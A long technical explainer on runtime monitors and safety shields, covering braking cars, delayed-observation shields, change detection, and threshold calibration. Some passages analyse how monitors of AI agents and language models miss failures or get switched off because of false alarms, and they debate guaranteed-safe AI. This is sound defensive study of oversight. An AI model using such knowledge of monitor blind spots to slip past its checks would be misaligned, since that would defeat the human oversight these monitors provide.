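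Another remedy is to check during operation whether the system still behaves like its model. Platzer (2019), in *Overview of Logical Foundations of Cyber-Physical Systems*, points out that renaming a verified model of a bouncing ball to "car" does not make a car safer. *ModelPlex*, a method by Mitsch and Platzer, is meant to close this gap between model and system. An offline proof first shows that every state the model can reach from permitted starting states is safe. ModelPlex then generates a monitor from the same model, which checks whether the model allows the step between two successive measured states. If it does, and the first state met the proof's starting conditions, the proof also covers the second state. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023), which applies formal verification to RSS, describes this as finishing the proof at runtime with concrete measurements. An ordinary runtime assurance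 monitor checks only whether control is safe, whereas ModelPlex also checks whether the physical behavior fits the model.

Suppose that in the car's model, full braking reduces the speed by at least 0.5 m/s every tenth of a second. On a wet road, the car starts braking at 20 m/s, 40 m from an obstacle, and a tenth of a second later its speed is 19.75 m/s. This drop is smaller than the model allows, so the monitor correctly reports a violation, and the guarantee no longer applies. By then the car is 38 m from the obstacle and needs 78 m to stop, so no backup can prevent a collision.

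A violation therefore has to be detectable while there is still room to respond. Koopman and colleagues suggest that a car could apply its brakes occasionally to check that they still work as assumed. A short test 100 m from the obstacle would reveal the wet road in time, provided the surface doesn't get worse afterward.

Sensor error weakens the check too. If each speed reading can be wrong by 0.15 m/s, the difference between two readings can be wrong by 0.3 m/s. A measured drop of 0.25 m/s is then compatible with a true drop of 0.5 m/s, so the wet road passes the check. *Verified Runtime Validation for Partially Observable Hybrid Systems* (Mitsch and Platzer, 2018) extends the method to systems whose sensors reveal only part of the state. With a known error bound, the monitor can still detect the wet road by comparing speeds over a longer interval, but the alarm comes later.

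### Monitoring the assumptions

ModelPlex checks steps against a whole model. Rushby proposes a looser method for any safety argument, writing each assumption as an explicit premise of a theorem and then monitoring as many premises as possible. A violated premise isn't always dangerous, because the current manoeuvre may not depend on it, so the response can range from a log entry to an immediate repair.

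Some assumptions are hard to monitor. On the Boeing 777, the monitor would have had to detect that a second accelerometer was faulty, and Rushby remarks that fault tolerance would be easy if engineers could always detect faulty components. For such cases, he suggests recording how the software behaves during thorough testing and raising an alarm when it behaves differently in service. The baseline has to come from tests because a model derived from the program code would contain the same false assumption, so the faulty behaviour would look normal. An alarm may still mean only that the testers never tried that situation.

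Monitoring the result instead of the premise can also help. In February 2005, two engines of an Airbus A340 stopped over Europe because their tanks were empty, although other tanks held plenty of fuel. The computer in charge worked out the right pumping commands but could no longer send them, and the backup systems did not take over. Rushby notes that faulty requirements caused the problem, so a monitor for low-level requirements would have found nothing wrong. A simple rule that the pumps must run at least once an hour would not have required anyone to foresee this fault.

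Ruchkin, Cleaveland and colleagues (2021), in *Confidence Monitoring and Composition for Dynamic Assurance of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems*, use a monitor for each assumption behind a safety proof to estimate the probability that it holds. Their example is an underwater vehicle that follows a pipeline and avoids obstacles. The proof assumes, among other things, that the vehicle responds to commands as modelled, that errors in the measured distances stay within bounds, and that the obstacle detector neither misses obstacles nor reports ones that aren't there. A formula combines the estimates, leaving out assumptions that don't matter at the moment. For example, if the detector is reporting an obstacle, it has not missed one, so the formula leaves out the assumption that it doesn't miss obstacles.

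This step is easy to get wrong, and the printed formula swaps two assumptions. According to the paper's explanation, the assumption about missed obstacles matters when the detector reports nothing, and the assumption about false detections matters when it reports an obstacle. The formula reverses these cases, so taken literally it would ignore the risk of a missed obstacle when the sonar shows clear water. Swapping the two assumptions back corrects it.

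The probabilities also can't simply be multiplied, because one blurry sonar image can break several assumptions at once. If four assumptions each hold with probability 0.8, multiplication gives 0.41 for all four holding together. Without knowing how they depend on each other, we can guarantee only a probability of at least 0.2. Ruchkin and colleagues plan to model these dependencies, but their paper describes the approach without testing it. They also leave open how to predict whether an assumption that holds now will continue to hold. A car needs that prediction before it relies on the next 40 m of road.

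### Hidden states and unknown probabilities

If a shield cannot observe the full state, it can track every state compatible with the actions and observations so far. *Compositional shield synthesis for safe reinforcement learning in partial observability* calls this set the *belief support*. After each action, the shield collects every state that could follow from a state in the old set, then removes those that don't fit the new observation. It permits an action only if the agent can still stay safe whichever belief support results.

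Suppose the car in the six-state game has no speedometer but is known to start far away and slow. Coasting takes it to "near, slow", and braking stops it. After every permitted action, the belief support still contains only one state, so the shield can protect the car without measuring its speed. A shield that used only the current distance could not distinguish "near, slow" from "near, fast".

This works only if the model contains every transition that can occur, though it doesn't need their exact probabilities. If a downhill stretch speeds up a coasting car and the model has no such transition, the set no longer contains the true state. The shield then permits actions for a state that the car isn't in, and observing distance alone may not reveal the mistake. The method also takes a lot of computation, since n states have 2ⁿ − 1 possible belief supports, which is 63 for six states and about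 a billion for thirty.

Shields that allow a small risk also need probabilities, which in practice have to come from data. In *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues (2026) sample each action many times and calculate an interval for the probability of every outcome. They design the shield for the worst values within these intervals. Every policy the shield allows meets the required safety level if the intervals contain the true probabilities, which they do with a chosen confidence, such as 95%.

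They tested this on a media-streaming task and two kinds of grid game, with up to 20,000 samples per action and state. With small or moderate numbers of samples, shields built from simple averages often missed the required safety level, while the robust shields met it. Each safety figure comes from only 15 episodes, repeated with three random seeds, so the experiments could not detect small shortfalls. With very few samples, the intervals were sometimes so wide that no shield could meet the requirement.

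Data cannot show that an outcome is impossible. If none of 1,000 trial brakings encounters ice, a 95% interval for the probability of ice still extends to 0.37%. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues therefore assume either that the possible transitions are known or that none has a probability below a known minimum. A more basic assumption is that the samples come from the environment in which the agent will operate. This was true in their experiments because the same simulator supplied the samples and the operating environment. Twenty thousand samples from one diabetes patient would narrow the intervals around that patient's values, but the 95% level would not apply to another patient.

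### Can a proof cover the physical world?

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) calls for guarantees of this kind for far more capable AI systems. *In response to critiques of guaranteed safe AI* (Ammann) summarises the design's three parts: a mathematical model of the world, a specification of what counts as safe, and a verifier. The verifier must show that an AI system's output meets the specification in the model before the output takes effect. The main argument for the design is that testers cannot try every input and environment, so tests alone cannot support a strong guarantee about a system that might do great harm.

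Andrew Dickson's *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) accepts that proofs work for software but doubts that they can be extended to physical threats, for which nobody has complete models or complete measurements of the starting conditions. For example, proving that a DNA synthesis machine can never produce a dangerous virus would require predicting virulence, which Dickson thinks would require simulating an entire human body at the molecular level.

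Ammann, who co-wrote the original paper, answers that a model must be true but need not be exact. A model that puts a temperature below 50 degrees can support a proof without predicting the temperature. For the virus, it would be enough to model each of its proteins against the proteins on the surface of a human cell and check whether any could help the virus enter. Because this check over-approximates the danger, it would also reject some useful gene therapies. Ammann concedes that the check is beyond current capabilities. It would also be sound only if every route to infection involved such an interaction, and a route the modellers overlooked would be a missing variable, like the slope of the road.

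This answers the demand for exactness, but a model wide enough to be true may still be too wide to be useful, as happened with the following distance on ice. One commenter on Ammann's post, who had attended the workshop where the original paper was drafted, called it "risible" to claim that useful over-approximations are feasible, and asked for a demonstration. Another asked what a sound over-approximation of human psychology would look like. Ammann doesn't claim to have one. He limits the approach to fields with solid science and no chaotic dynamics, such as electrical grids and supply chains, and rules out chatbots because natural language is too open to specify.

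The first commenter also argued that runtime monitoring would be pointless if there really were a guarantee. This objection is weaker, because the guarantee is conditional and a monitor in the style of ModelPlex checks whether the conditions still hold. Ammann relies on such monitors to trigger a switch to a more cautious policy when the data depart from the model. But, as with the wet road, the switch helps only if a safe policy is still available at that point.

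Steve Omohundro, another co-author, narrowed the claim in reply to the critics. In his version, the DNA machine makes only sequences from an approved list, drawn up by a biosafety board for example, and does not predict virulence. The proof shows that the machine can make nothing else. This is much easier to prove because it concerns the machine and its software and needs no model of the human body. The board must still judge whether the listed sequences are harmless, and the proof assumes that they are.

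## Detection delay and the time left to act

So far we have assumed that the braking monitor applies the brakes the instant the distance reaches 40 m. In practice, the car keeps moving while the monitor takes a reading, processes it and sends a command, and while the brakes build up pressure. The *detection delay* is the time from when danger begins to when the monitor reports it. The *reaction time* is longer because it also includes switching control and waiting for the correction to take effect.

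### A budget of 0.3 seconds

Suppose the engineers have established these upper limits for the car:

| Stage | What takes the time | Limit |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sampling | The car may cross the threshold just after a reading and must wait for the next | 0.10 s |
| Computation | The monitor processes the reading and checks the rule | 0.05 s |
| Communication | The reading and the command travel over the car's network | 0.02 s |
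| Switching | The backup controller takes over the pedals | 0.03 s |
| Actuation | The brakes build up to full force | 0.10 s |
| Total | | 0.30 s |

Let T(s) be the shortest time in which the system could leave the recoverable set from state s, allowing for any action by the main controller. To guarantee prevention, the worst-case reaction time must be shorter than T(s) in the state where the reaction begins. SOTER's two-period check is a version of this condition, and its drone crashed when the backup started too late. T(s) is zero at the edge of the recoverable set, so a 40 m threshold leaves a car at 20 m/s no time to react.

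Suppose the main controller can accelerate at 2 m/s² until the brakes act. In 0.3 s the speed rises from 20 to 20.6 m/s, and the car needs

$$20 \cdot 0.3 + \tfrac{1}{2} \cdot 2 \cdot 0.3^2 + \frac{20.6^2}{2 \cdot 5} \approx 6.1 + 42.4 = 48.5 \text{ m}.$$

RSS uses these same terms for the rear car. Of the extra 8.5 m, 6 m is the distance covered in 0.3 s at 20 m/s, and most of the rest is needed because the car starts braking at a higher speed. If a limiter held the car to 20 m/s, 46 m would be enough. With the old threshold of 40 m, the accelerating car hits the obstacle at 9.2 m/s.

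The same calculation gives T(s) for other distances. At 20 m/s, a car 45 m from the obstacle can leave the recoverable set in 0.18 s, which is too soon for this monitor. At 60 m, the car can leave the set in 0.69 s.

*Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* warns that average latency is not enough for safety functions. In the sampling row, for example, the average wait for a reading is half a period, so the average reaction time is 0.25 s if the other rows always take their full time. A threshold based on that average would be 47.1 m, which is too short on about half of all approaches at full speed and acceleration, with impacts at up to 3.8 m/s. The survey says engineers also have to analyse old data, missed deadlines and interference from other programs along the path.

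### The margin between samples

The calculation for the car used exact equations of motion. A cruder bound works for any system whose state can change only so fast. Let h be a barrier function, zero or positive on the recoverable set. Suppose the state moves by at most V per second, and h changes by at most K for each unit the state moves. Then, at any time t after a sample at time tₖ,

$$h(t) \ge h(t_k) - KV\,(t - t_k).$$

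Let τ be the worst-case reaction time, including the wait for the next sample. Because h can fall at a rate of at most KV, the system is still in the recoverable set when the correction takes effect if the monitor leaves the main controller in charge only when h is at least KVτ.

For the car, h is the distance minus the stopping distance. When the car accelerates at a from speed v, h falls at v(1 + a/b), which is at most 28.8 m/s for speeds up to 20.6 m/s. The margin is 28.8 · 0.3 ≈ 8.7 m, slightly more than the exact 8.5 m. Using this margin at every speed is wasteful, because a car at 5 m/s needs only 2.2 m.

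Halving the sampling period reduces the margin by about 1.4 m at 20 m/s. Even with continuous sampling, the other stages would take 0.2 s, and the car would still need 45.7 m.

Barrier filters need a similar margin. *Control Barrier Functions in Sampled-Data Systems* (2021) points out that satisfying the barrier condition only at the sampling instants does not ensure safety. With γ = 2 per second, for example, a car coasting at 20 m/s satisfies the condition 50 m from the obstacle, so the filter lets it continue. If the next sample comes 0.6 s later, the car is at 38 m and can no longer stop in time. The paper therefore uses a stricter condition at each sample. The difference between the two conditions, called the "controller margin", bounds the error that can build up before the next update. A large margin can force the filter to use stronger control than necessary, so the paper looks for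 conditions with small margins.

*Zero-Order Control Barrier Functions for Sampled-Data Systems* (2024) compares the values of h at successive samples instead of using its rate of change. In simplified notation, the controller must choose an input for which

$$h_{k+1} \ge h_k - \gamma(h_k) + \delta,$$

where γ is now a function that limits the fall in one period, and δ is an extra margin for what happens between samples. With a suitable δ, the theorem guarantees safety at all times, including between samples.

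*Sample-and-Hold Safety with Control Barrier Functions* (2023) includes a weaker theorem, which guarantees that the system stays inside a slightly enlarged safe set if the sampling error is small enough. This may be acceptable where a small violation does no harm. It isn't acceptable for the braking car, so an engineer would have to start with a smaller safe set whose enlarged version still fits inside the recoverable set.

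The backup controller also works from samples. *Control Barrier Functions for Sampled-Data Systems with Input Delays* (2020) therefore computes the safe set for a backup that holds each command until its next update. Full braking is a constant command, so holding it between updates changes nothing. At 20 m/s, a backup that steers around the obstacle and updates every tenth of a second would hold each steering angle for 2 m, so its recoverable set has to allow for that.

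### Shields that work with old observations

In a safety game, delay is counted in steps. In *Safety Shielding under Delayed Observation*, Cano Córdoba, Palmisano and colleagues (2023) computed shields for agents whose observations arrive up to δ steps late. The newest state available to the shield is then δ steps old, so the shield also keeps a queue of the δ actions chosen since. From these it computes the belief support, which is the set of states the agent may be in now, and it permits only actions that are safe in all of them.

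Let ξ₀(s) be the set of permitted actions without delay, and let a₁ be the oldest action in the queue. The permitted set for delay d follows from the one for delay d − 1:

$$\xi_d(s; a_1, \dots, a_d) = \bigcap_{s'} \xi_{d-1}(s'; a_2, \dots, a_d),$$

where s′ runs through every state that can follow s after action a₁.

Suppose the six-state game from earlier has one added uncertainty: when a slow car coasts far from the obstacle, it may end the step near the obstacle or still far away, depending on the slope. Without delay, the shield lets a slow car far away coast or brake. With a one-step delay, if the last observation is "far, slow" and the queued action is "coast", the car is now either far, where coasting is safe, or near, where coasting causes a crash. Only braking is safe in both cases, so the shield may stop a car that still had plenty of room.

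Delay does harm only when the environment can do something relevant in the meantime. In the original six-state game, delay is harmless because every permitted action has only one possible outcome.

One way to solve the delayed game is to make the queue part of the state and solve an ordinary safety game. With three actions and a delay of three steps, this multiplies the number of states by 27. Cano Córdoba and colleagues build on an incremental algorithm by Chen and co-workers instead:

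1. Solve the game without delay.
2. Use the formula above to find the permitted actions for a delay of one step.
3. If a combination of state and queue has no permitted action left, forbid the choices that lead into it. This may empty other combinations, so repeat until nothing changes.
4. Discard the states from which the agent can no longer guarantee safety, and continue with the next longer delay.

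The shield also needs a plan for the first δ steps, before any observation has arrived. Discarding states early is sound because an agent that can win under a given delay can also win under any shorter one. Fränzle, Kröger and colleagues (2023), in *On the Existence of Reactive Strategies Resilient to Delay*, report that even a simple implementation of the incremental algorithm outperformed the direct reduction run with state-of-the-art solvers. They also prove that deciding whether an agent can win under every possible delay is PSPACE-complete, so no efficient general method is known.

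In the paper's example of a small game, the newest observation sometimes leaves two possible current states, which need opposite actions. The agent can still win because its stored history includes the observation before that one, which reveals the action the agent must have chosen since, and therefore its current state.

*You May Delay, but Time Will Not* (2025) studies actuation delay in a continuous-time game, where the controller's actions take effect only after a known delay.

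### Delayed shields in a driving simulator

Cano Córdoba and colleagues tested their shields in CARLA, a realistic driving simulator, with a deliberately reckless driving program. In one scenario, two cars approach a crossing and the shield controls only one of them. They model this as a game with about 1.1 million combinations of the two cars' distances to the crossing, in steps of 2 m up to 100 m, and their speeds, in steps of 1 m/s up to 20 m/s. Each time step lasts half a second, and each car can accelerate or brake at 2 m/s² or coast. After a delay of three steps, the other car's possible positions span 4.5 m and its possible speeds span 6 m/s.

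The shields avoided a collision in every scenario tested. As the delay grew, they braked earlier and interfered for longer. They also switched on and off repeatedly, because they responded to the most dangerous move the other car could make, and the car often did something less dangerous. In a second scenario, pedestrians at a crosswalk could move 1 m per step in any direction, and there were again no safety violations.

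The table shows the time to compute each shield. The zero-delay figure for two cars comes from Cano Córdoba's later thesis, *Towards Responsible AI*. The last two rows are averages over 100 games of 2,000 steps in a separate gridworld test, where a robot collects treasures while a child chases it.

| Delay in steps | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Computing time, two cars | 1.5 s | 13 s | 48 s | 167 s |
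| Computing time, pedestrians | 0.8 s | 9 s | 34 s | 119 s |
| Treasures collected | 42.5 | 34.3 | 31.5 | 26.8 |
| Interventions by the shield | 90.9 | 107.5 | 114.1 | 122.0 |

After the first step of delay, each further step multiplies the computation time by between three and four. This fits the growth of the queue, whose number of possible contents triples with each step. The computation runs before the car drives, so 167 seconds is not a problem in itself, but ten steps would take days at this rate.

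In the gridworld, three steps of delay lower the robot's score by 37%, and the first step of delay accounts for about half of that loss. The robot has to stay further from the child's last observed position because the child may have come closer since.

These scores are for a shield that replaces an unsafe action with the permitted action that leaves the robot, on average, furthest from any unsafe state. Cano Córdoba and colleagues also tried choosing the action leading to the states that tolerate the longest delays. The results were nearly the same, although the thesis proves that the two measures can differ by any amount in specially built games.

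In the pedestrian test, the simulation occasionally reached states in which the shield had no permitted action left. Cano Córdoba and colleagues attribute this to discretisation errors, which come from rounding distances and speeds. For example, a car coasting at 5 m/s covers 2.5 m in half a second, which a 2 m grid cannot represent exactly. The real car can then end up in a cell that is not among the next states allowed in the game. The designers deliberately overestimated acceleration and underestimated braking, but that does not ensure that the model includes every state the real car can reach next.

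In such a state, the shield's inductive proof no longer holds. According to the thesis, the shield's behaviour there is undefined, so the absence of violations was observed in testing, not proved. The thesis also suggests that a finer grid could make the errors negligible, but a full guarantee would need an over-approximation that includes every cell the car can reach after rounding. A default action such as full braking would be sensible in either case.

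### When danger shows only in noisy data

The car's budget was based on detecting danger from a single reading below the threshold. Some dangers show only as a shift in noisy data, where a single reading is weak evidence. Waiting for more readings makes detection more reliable but leaves less time to act. The theory of *quickest change detection* describes how much waiting is unavoidable.

Suppose the readings follow a distribution with density p₀ until some unknown moment and p₁ afterwards. The standard method, called CUSUM, keeps a running score of the evidence for a change:

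$$\Lambda_n = \max\left(0,\; \Lambda_{n-1} + \ln\frac{p_1(X_n)}{p_0(X_n)}\right).$$

The score rises when a reading Xₙ is more likely after the change than before it, and falls when the reading is less likely after the change, though never below zero. The monitor raises an alarm when the score reaches a threshold. According to *Real-time financial surveillance via quickest change-point detection methods* (2015), a threshold of ln γ ensures that the mean time between false alarms is at least γ samples.

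After the change, each reading adds on average

$$D = \int p_1(x)\,\ln\frac{p_1(x)}{p_0(x)}\,dx$$

to the score. This is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how easily the data reveal the change. A score that rises by D per reading and has to reach ln γ takes about ln(γ)/D readings. Lorden proved in 1971 that, for large γ, no method with the same limit on false alarms can do substantially better. As *Beyond boundaries* (2024) explains, no method has the shortest mean delay for every possible moment of change. Lorden therefore compared methods by their mean delay in the worst case, over all moments of change and all readings before it. By this measure CUSUM is exactly optimal for every γ, as *Quickest Change Detection for Unnormalized Statistical Models* (2023) notes.

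Suppose an obstacle shifts the average of a noisy radar signal by one standard deviation. For normally distributed noise, this gives D = 0.5. The radar delivers ten readings a second, and the engineers accept one false alarm per million readings, or about one every 28 hours. The mean worst-case delay is then about 13.8/0.5 ≈ 28 readings, during which a car at 20 m/s travels 55 m. The car needs another 40 m to brake, so the shift must appear in the radar signal when the car is at least 95 m from the obstacle. The other delays in the budget add to this distance.

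| Shift in standard deviations | D | Readings needed | Distance at 20 m/s |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 0.125 | 111 | 221 m |
| 1 | 0.5 | 28 | 55 m |
| 2 | 2 | 7 | 14 m |

A clearer signal shortens the delay far more than tolerating extra false alarms does. Doubling the shift cuts the delay to a quarter, while accepting ten times as many false alarms shortens it by fewer than five of the 28 readings. Taking readings more often also helps, provided that their errors are independent. A hundred readings a second would then reduce the 55 m to 5.5 m, but successive radar errors often have a common cause.

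*Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* (2026) applies the same floor to detecting the point in an answer where a language model starts to make things up. The detector reads 33 measurements at each token, the unit of text in which a language model writes. Under a simplified model of the data, D is about 3.5, so a detector with one false alarm per million tokens would need at least about four tokens to detect the change.

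ln(γ)/D is a mean delay, so it cannot serve as an upper limit in the reaction-time budget. "Worst-case" refers only to the moment of change and the earlier readings. Unlucky noise can delay the alarm much longer, and if the noise is normally distributed, the delay has no upper limit. A monitor that relies on such a signal can support a probabilistic guarantee, but not the claim that no run reaches an unsafe state.

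### Failures too fast for periodic checks

Many monitors run at fixed intervals that suit slow faults only. Damera and Baras (2026), in *A SysML v2 Domain Library for ROS 2 Robot Architectures*, generate a monitor that compares a robot's running software with its design every five seconds. It reports, for example, a missing program or a broken connection. They prove that a departure from the design is reported within

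$$\delta + h + \eta$$

of its start, provided that it lasts long enough. Here δ is the time the software needs to show the change reliably, h is the longest gap between samples, and η is the time to publish the report. With half a second for δ, five seconds for h and a tenth of a second for η, the bound is 5.6 s. A car at 20 m/s covers 112 m in that time.

Damera and Baras tested the monitor with three deliberate faults, and it reported each one from its first cycle. Because the faults were already present at the first check, the experiment confirms that the comparison works but hardly tests the time bound.

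The theorem does not cover a fault that ends before the next sample. If a fault lasts one second and starts at a random point in a five-second cycle, a sample falls within it only 20% of the time, and even then the software may not yet show the change. A record of clean samples is therefore weak evidence that no brief faults occurred. Gopinath's strict condition for reasoning from samples alone is that nothing happening between them may change what the monitor observes. The margin KVτ relaxes this condition by allowing sufficiently slow changes between samples.

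A sudden failure such as a burst tyre may have no useful bound on its rate of change, in which case no sampling period is short enough. The engineer can still assume that a tyre may burst at any moment and keep the car in states from which it could recover. If a burst tyre halves the braking, as the wet road did, the car has to keep the wet-road distance of 80 m, plus the margin for the reaction time, even while its tyres are sound.

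Lower speed also gives a monitor more time. A robot gripper moving at 1 m/s reaches a hand 5 cm away in 0.05 s, too soon for a monitor that needs 0.1 s to detect the hand. At 0.25 m/s the gripper takes 0.2 s, which leaves 0.1 s for stopping. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* also recommends force limits that operate locally, without waiting for high-level reasoning, and mechanical measures such as light arms, flexible joints and clutches. The mechanical measures work without detection, but they only soften contact.

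## Setting the threshold and controlling missed alarms

A monitor that reacts fast enough can still miss a failure if its threshold is set wrong. The *miss rate* is the probability that the monitor raises no alarm when a failure is coming. For the braking car's distance threshold, the miss rate is zero as long as the assumptions hold, because the threshold is derived from the worst case in a model. Many systems have no model good enough to derive a threshold this way, so engineers fit the threshold to recorded data and accept some misses.

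### Thresholds from a worst case and thresholds from data

Feng, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Shielding via Parametric Safety Proofs*, use both kinds of limit in a shield for a train on a track of unknown slope. The shield knows the most that any slope can add to the train's acceleration. With that limit alone, it has to assume the steepest descent everywhere. While the train runs, the shield also measures the slope's actual effect and computes a tighter limit for the current stretch. The measurements contain random errors, which the paper assumes to be normally distributed with a known standard deviation σ. If the measured effect is ω, the new limit is

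$$\omega + \sigma z_\varepsilon,$$

where z_ε is the number of standard deviations that a normal error exceeds with probability ε. The limit is therefore too low with probability ε. Further from the place of measurement, the shield adds a term that grows with distance, because the slope may have changed.

Suppose the road's slope can reduce the car's 5 m/s² of braking by at most 1 m/s². On a stretch of constant slope, the sensor measures the slope's effect as 0.2 m/s², with σ = 0.1 m/s².

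| Source of the limit | Slope effect assumed | Threshold at 20 m/s |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Worst case | 1 m/s² | 50 m |
| One measurement, ε = 0.000001 | 0.68 m/s² | 46.2 m |
| One measurement, ε = 0.01 | 0.43 m/s² | 43.8 m |
| Average of 25 measurements, ε = 0.000001 | 0.30 m/s² | 42.5 m |

The 50 m threshold is sound if no road is steeper than assumed. The other three thresholds can be too short even when every assumption holds, but the probability of this is known. More data can shorten the threshold without raising that probability, while a larger ε shortens it but increases the risk.

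The calculation is valid only if nobody selects measurements by their values. Suppose the shield computed a limit with ε = 0.01 from each of 100 independent measurements and kept the lowest. The chance that this limit is too low would be 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. Feng and colleagues therefore let the software choose and weight measurements by where and when they became available, but not by their values. They also forbid using the same measurement again in a later control cycle, since the train's position by then may depend on the earlier reading.

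### A monitor fitted to recorded runs

The slope's effect on braking is simple physics, but for many AI agents nobody has a model that connects a measurement to failure, so the threshold has to come from past runs alone. *Automata from Agent Traces* (Cho, Cardenoso Fernandez and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor whose threshold is set this way. It was built for SWE-agent, a program in which a language model tries to repair software, and failure means only that the repair did not work. The monitor follows the agent's steps, such as searching, editing and submitting, and computes a cycle rate, which measures how much the agent repeats itself. It raises an alarm when the cycle rate exceeds a threshold taken from the training runs.

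Cho and colleagues report *recall*, the share of failures that the monitor catches, and *precision*, the share of its alarms that are justified. At the lowest of four thresholds, the monitor caught 85.2% of failures with a precision of 86.4%. The test set contained 400 runs, of which 84.3% failed, so the published percentages correspond to these counts:

| Cycle-rate threshold | Failures caught (of 337) | Failures missed | Successful runs flagged (of 63) |
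| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.750 | 287 | 50 | 45 |
| 0.842 | 220 | 117 | 23 |
| 0.917 | 131 | 206 | 6 |
| 0.957 | 38 | 299 | 0 |

At the lowest threshold, the monitor's precision was 86.4%, only slightly above the 84.3% that an alarm on every run would have had. It flagged 332 of the 400 runs, including 71% of the successful ones. Flagging 332 runs at random would have caught about 280 failures, only seven fewer than the monitor did. The cycle rate carries some information, since at the higher thresholds the monitor catches clearly more failures than chance would. But no threshold in the table gives both few misses and few false alarms.

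Cho and colleagues recommend the highest threshold for automatic intervention, where a false alarm is harmful, and the lowest for alerting a human. That is reasonable for software repairs, but the highest threshold misses 89% of failures, so it would give little protection against catastrophic ones.

Precision also falls as failures become rarer. Suppose an agent failed in 1% of its runs, and the monitor had the same recall and flagged the same share of successful runs. Only about one alarm in 25 would be justified at the threshold of 0.917, and about one in 84 at 0.750.

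An operator who checks 25 alarms and finds only one real problem has a motive to raise the threshold or switch the monitor off, because every alarm takes time to check, while prevented failures are rare and may be hard to recognise. If the operator does either, the system runs with a different threshold from the one the engineers tested, or without the monitor. Keeping the miss rate low in practice therefore requires a false-alarm rate that operators can tolerate.

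*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields* (Jansen, Könighofer and colleagues, 2018) describes "iterative weakening", in which a shield permits riskier actions when the agent stops making progress and returns to its stricter setting once progress resumes. But the agent may have stopped because every way forward is dangerous, in which case the shield loosens when the agent most needs protection.

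### Bounding the miss rate with recorded failures

The counts in the table describe one test. *Conformal calibration* is a statistical method that uses records from such a test to derive a guarantee about the next case, without a model of how failures arise.

Suppose engineers have records of n failures. For each one they note the highest warning score that the monitor computed while there was still time to prevent the failure. They sort these scores and place the threshold at the k-th smallest, S₍ₖ₎. The monitor raises an alarm when the score reaches the threshold, so it misses the next failure if that failure's score Sₙ₊₁ is below S₍ₖ₎. The bound follows in three steps:

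1. Assume that the n + 1 scores are *exchangeable*, meaning that every order in which they could have occurred is equally likely. The new score is then equally likely to take any rank from 1 to n + 1, with ties broken at random.
2. If the monitor misses the new failure, at most k − 1 recorded scores are as low as the new one. Its rank is therefore at most k.
3. The probability of a rank of at most k is k/(n + 1), so

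$$P(\text{miss}) = P(S_{n+1} < S_{(k)}) \le \frac{k}{n+1}.$$

Setting k = 1 gives the lowest bound and puts the threshold at the lowest score among the recorded failures. A bound of 10% then needs at least 9 recorded failures, a bound of 1% needs 99, and a bound of 0.1% needs 999. No other way of choosing the threshold reduces these numbers, because a new failure has a 1/(n + 1) chance of scoring lower than all n recorded ones.

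This is no obstacle for software repairs, because Cho and colleagues' full collection contains 1,666 failed runs of SWE-agent, enough for a bound of 0.06%. Aircraft crash too rarely to supply such records, and nobody would wait for 999 crashes before setting a threshold. Even if engineers used the 12 aircraft that Auto GCAS is said to have saved as recorded failures, the lowest possible bound would be 1/13, or 7.7%. They would also be misusing the theorem, because the list contains only cases in which the system intervened, so every score already exceeds the old threshold and the missed cases are absent.

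The guarantee also doesn't limit false alarms. Suppose the engineers used the 337 failures in Cho and colleagues' test set as the records and wanted a miss rate of at most 5%. They would place the threshold at the 16th smallest score, since 16/338 is 4.7%. The threshold of 0.750 missed 50 failures, so the new threshold would have to be lower and would flag at least 45 of the 63 successful runs.

Calibration can also use successful runs, which are usually plentiful, to bound false alarms instead of missed alarms. *Anytime-Valid Runtime Monitoring of Learned Barrier Certificates* (Cao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) mentions a robot monitor by Rao and co-workers whose threshold comes from successful runs. But no number of successful runs can establish how high the score rises before a failure.

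### Averages and unfamiliar failures

The bound k/(n + 1) applies to the miss rate averaged over all the sets of records that the engineers might have collected. The true miss rate for the set they have may be higher. With k = 1 and independent failures, the true miss rate exceeds p if none of the n recorded scores falls in the lowest fraction p of all possible failure scores. The probability of this is (1 − p)ⁿ. With 999 records, the true miss rate has a 37% chance of exceeding 0.001 and a 5% chance of exceeding 0.003.

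The bound is also an average over all kinds of failure. If 90% of failures develop slowly and 10% suddenly, a monitor that misses half of the sudden ones and none of the slow ones still has a miss rate of 5%. Engineers can calibrate the monitor separately for each kind if they have enough records of each. Cao and colleagues point out that predictive monitors based on conformal methods, including versions that adapt to changing conditions, have only average or long-run guarantees.

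Exchangeability holds if the recorded failures and the next one are independent draws from the same source. It breaks when the system changes, when one cause produces a cluster of failures, or when the records come from a different source. A simulator can generate 999 crashes overnight, but the resulting bound applies only to the next simulated crash. Much can change from one patient to another even within a single simulator, as Kwon and colleagues found with simulated diabetes patients.

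Even a small share of new failures can push the miss rate far above a low bound. Suppose calibration bounds the miss rate at 0.001, but 5% of the failures in operation are of a kind that isn't in the records, and the monitor misses all of them. The overall miss rate is then up to 0.95 · 0.001 + 0.05, or about 5.1%. Collecting more records of the old kinds of failure would barely lower it.

### Risk per step and risk per run

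A probabilistic shield has a different kind of threshold. Instead of a warning score, it uses the probability of failure that a model assigns to each action. Jansen and colleagues' shield computes r(a), the lowest probability of a failure that is still achievable after action a. It permits the action if

$$\delta \cdot r(a) \le r_{\min},$$

where r_min is the value for the safest available action and δ lies between 0 and 1. With δ = 1, only the safest actions remain, and with δ = 0 the shield permits everything.

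The threshold is relative to the risk of the safest action. With δ = 0.5, the shield permits actions up to twice as risky as the safest one, so the limit is 0.002 if the safest action has a risk of 0.001, but 0.6 if it has a risk of 0.3. Jansen and colleagues chose a relative threshold because an absolute limit could leave an agent in a bad state with no permitted action. They define r(a) as the risk of taking action a and then choosing as safely as possible, and acknowledge that a sequence of bad choices can therefore fail with high probability.

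In their experiments with the arcade game Pac-Man, the shield computed risks only over the next ten steps. In a small maze with one ghost, the shielded learner won 84% of its training games, compared with 4% without the shield. With three ghosts in a larger maze it won 7%, compared with 1%, and with four ghosts neither learner won a game. The shield still improved the scores, but its risk calculation didn't cover cases where the ghosts took more than ten steps to surround the player.

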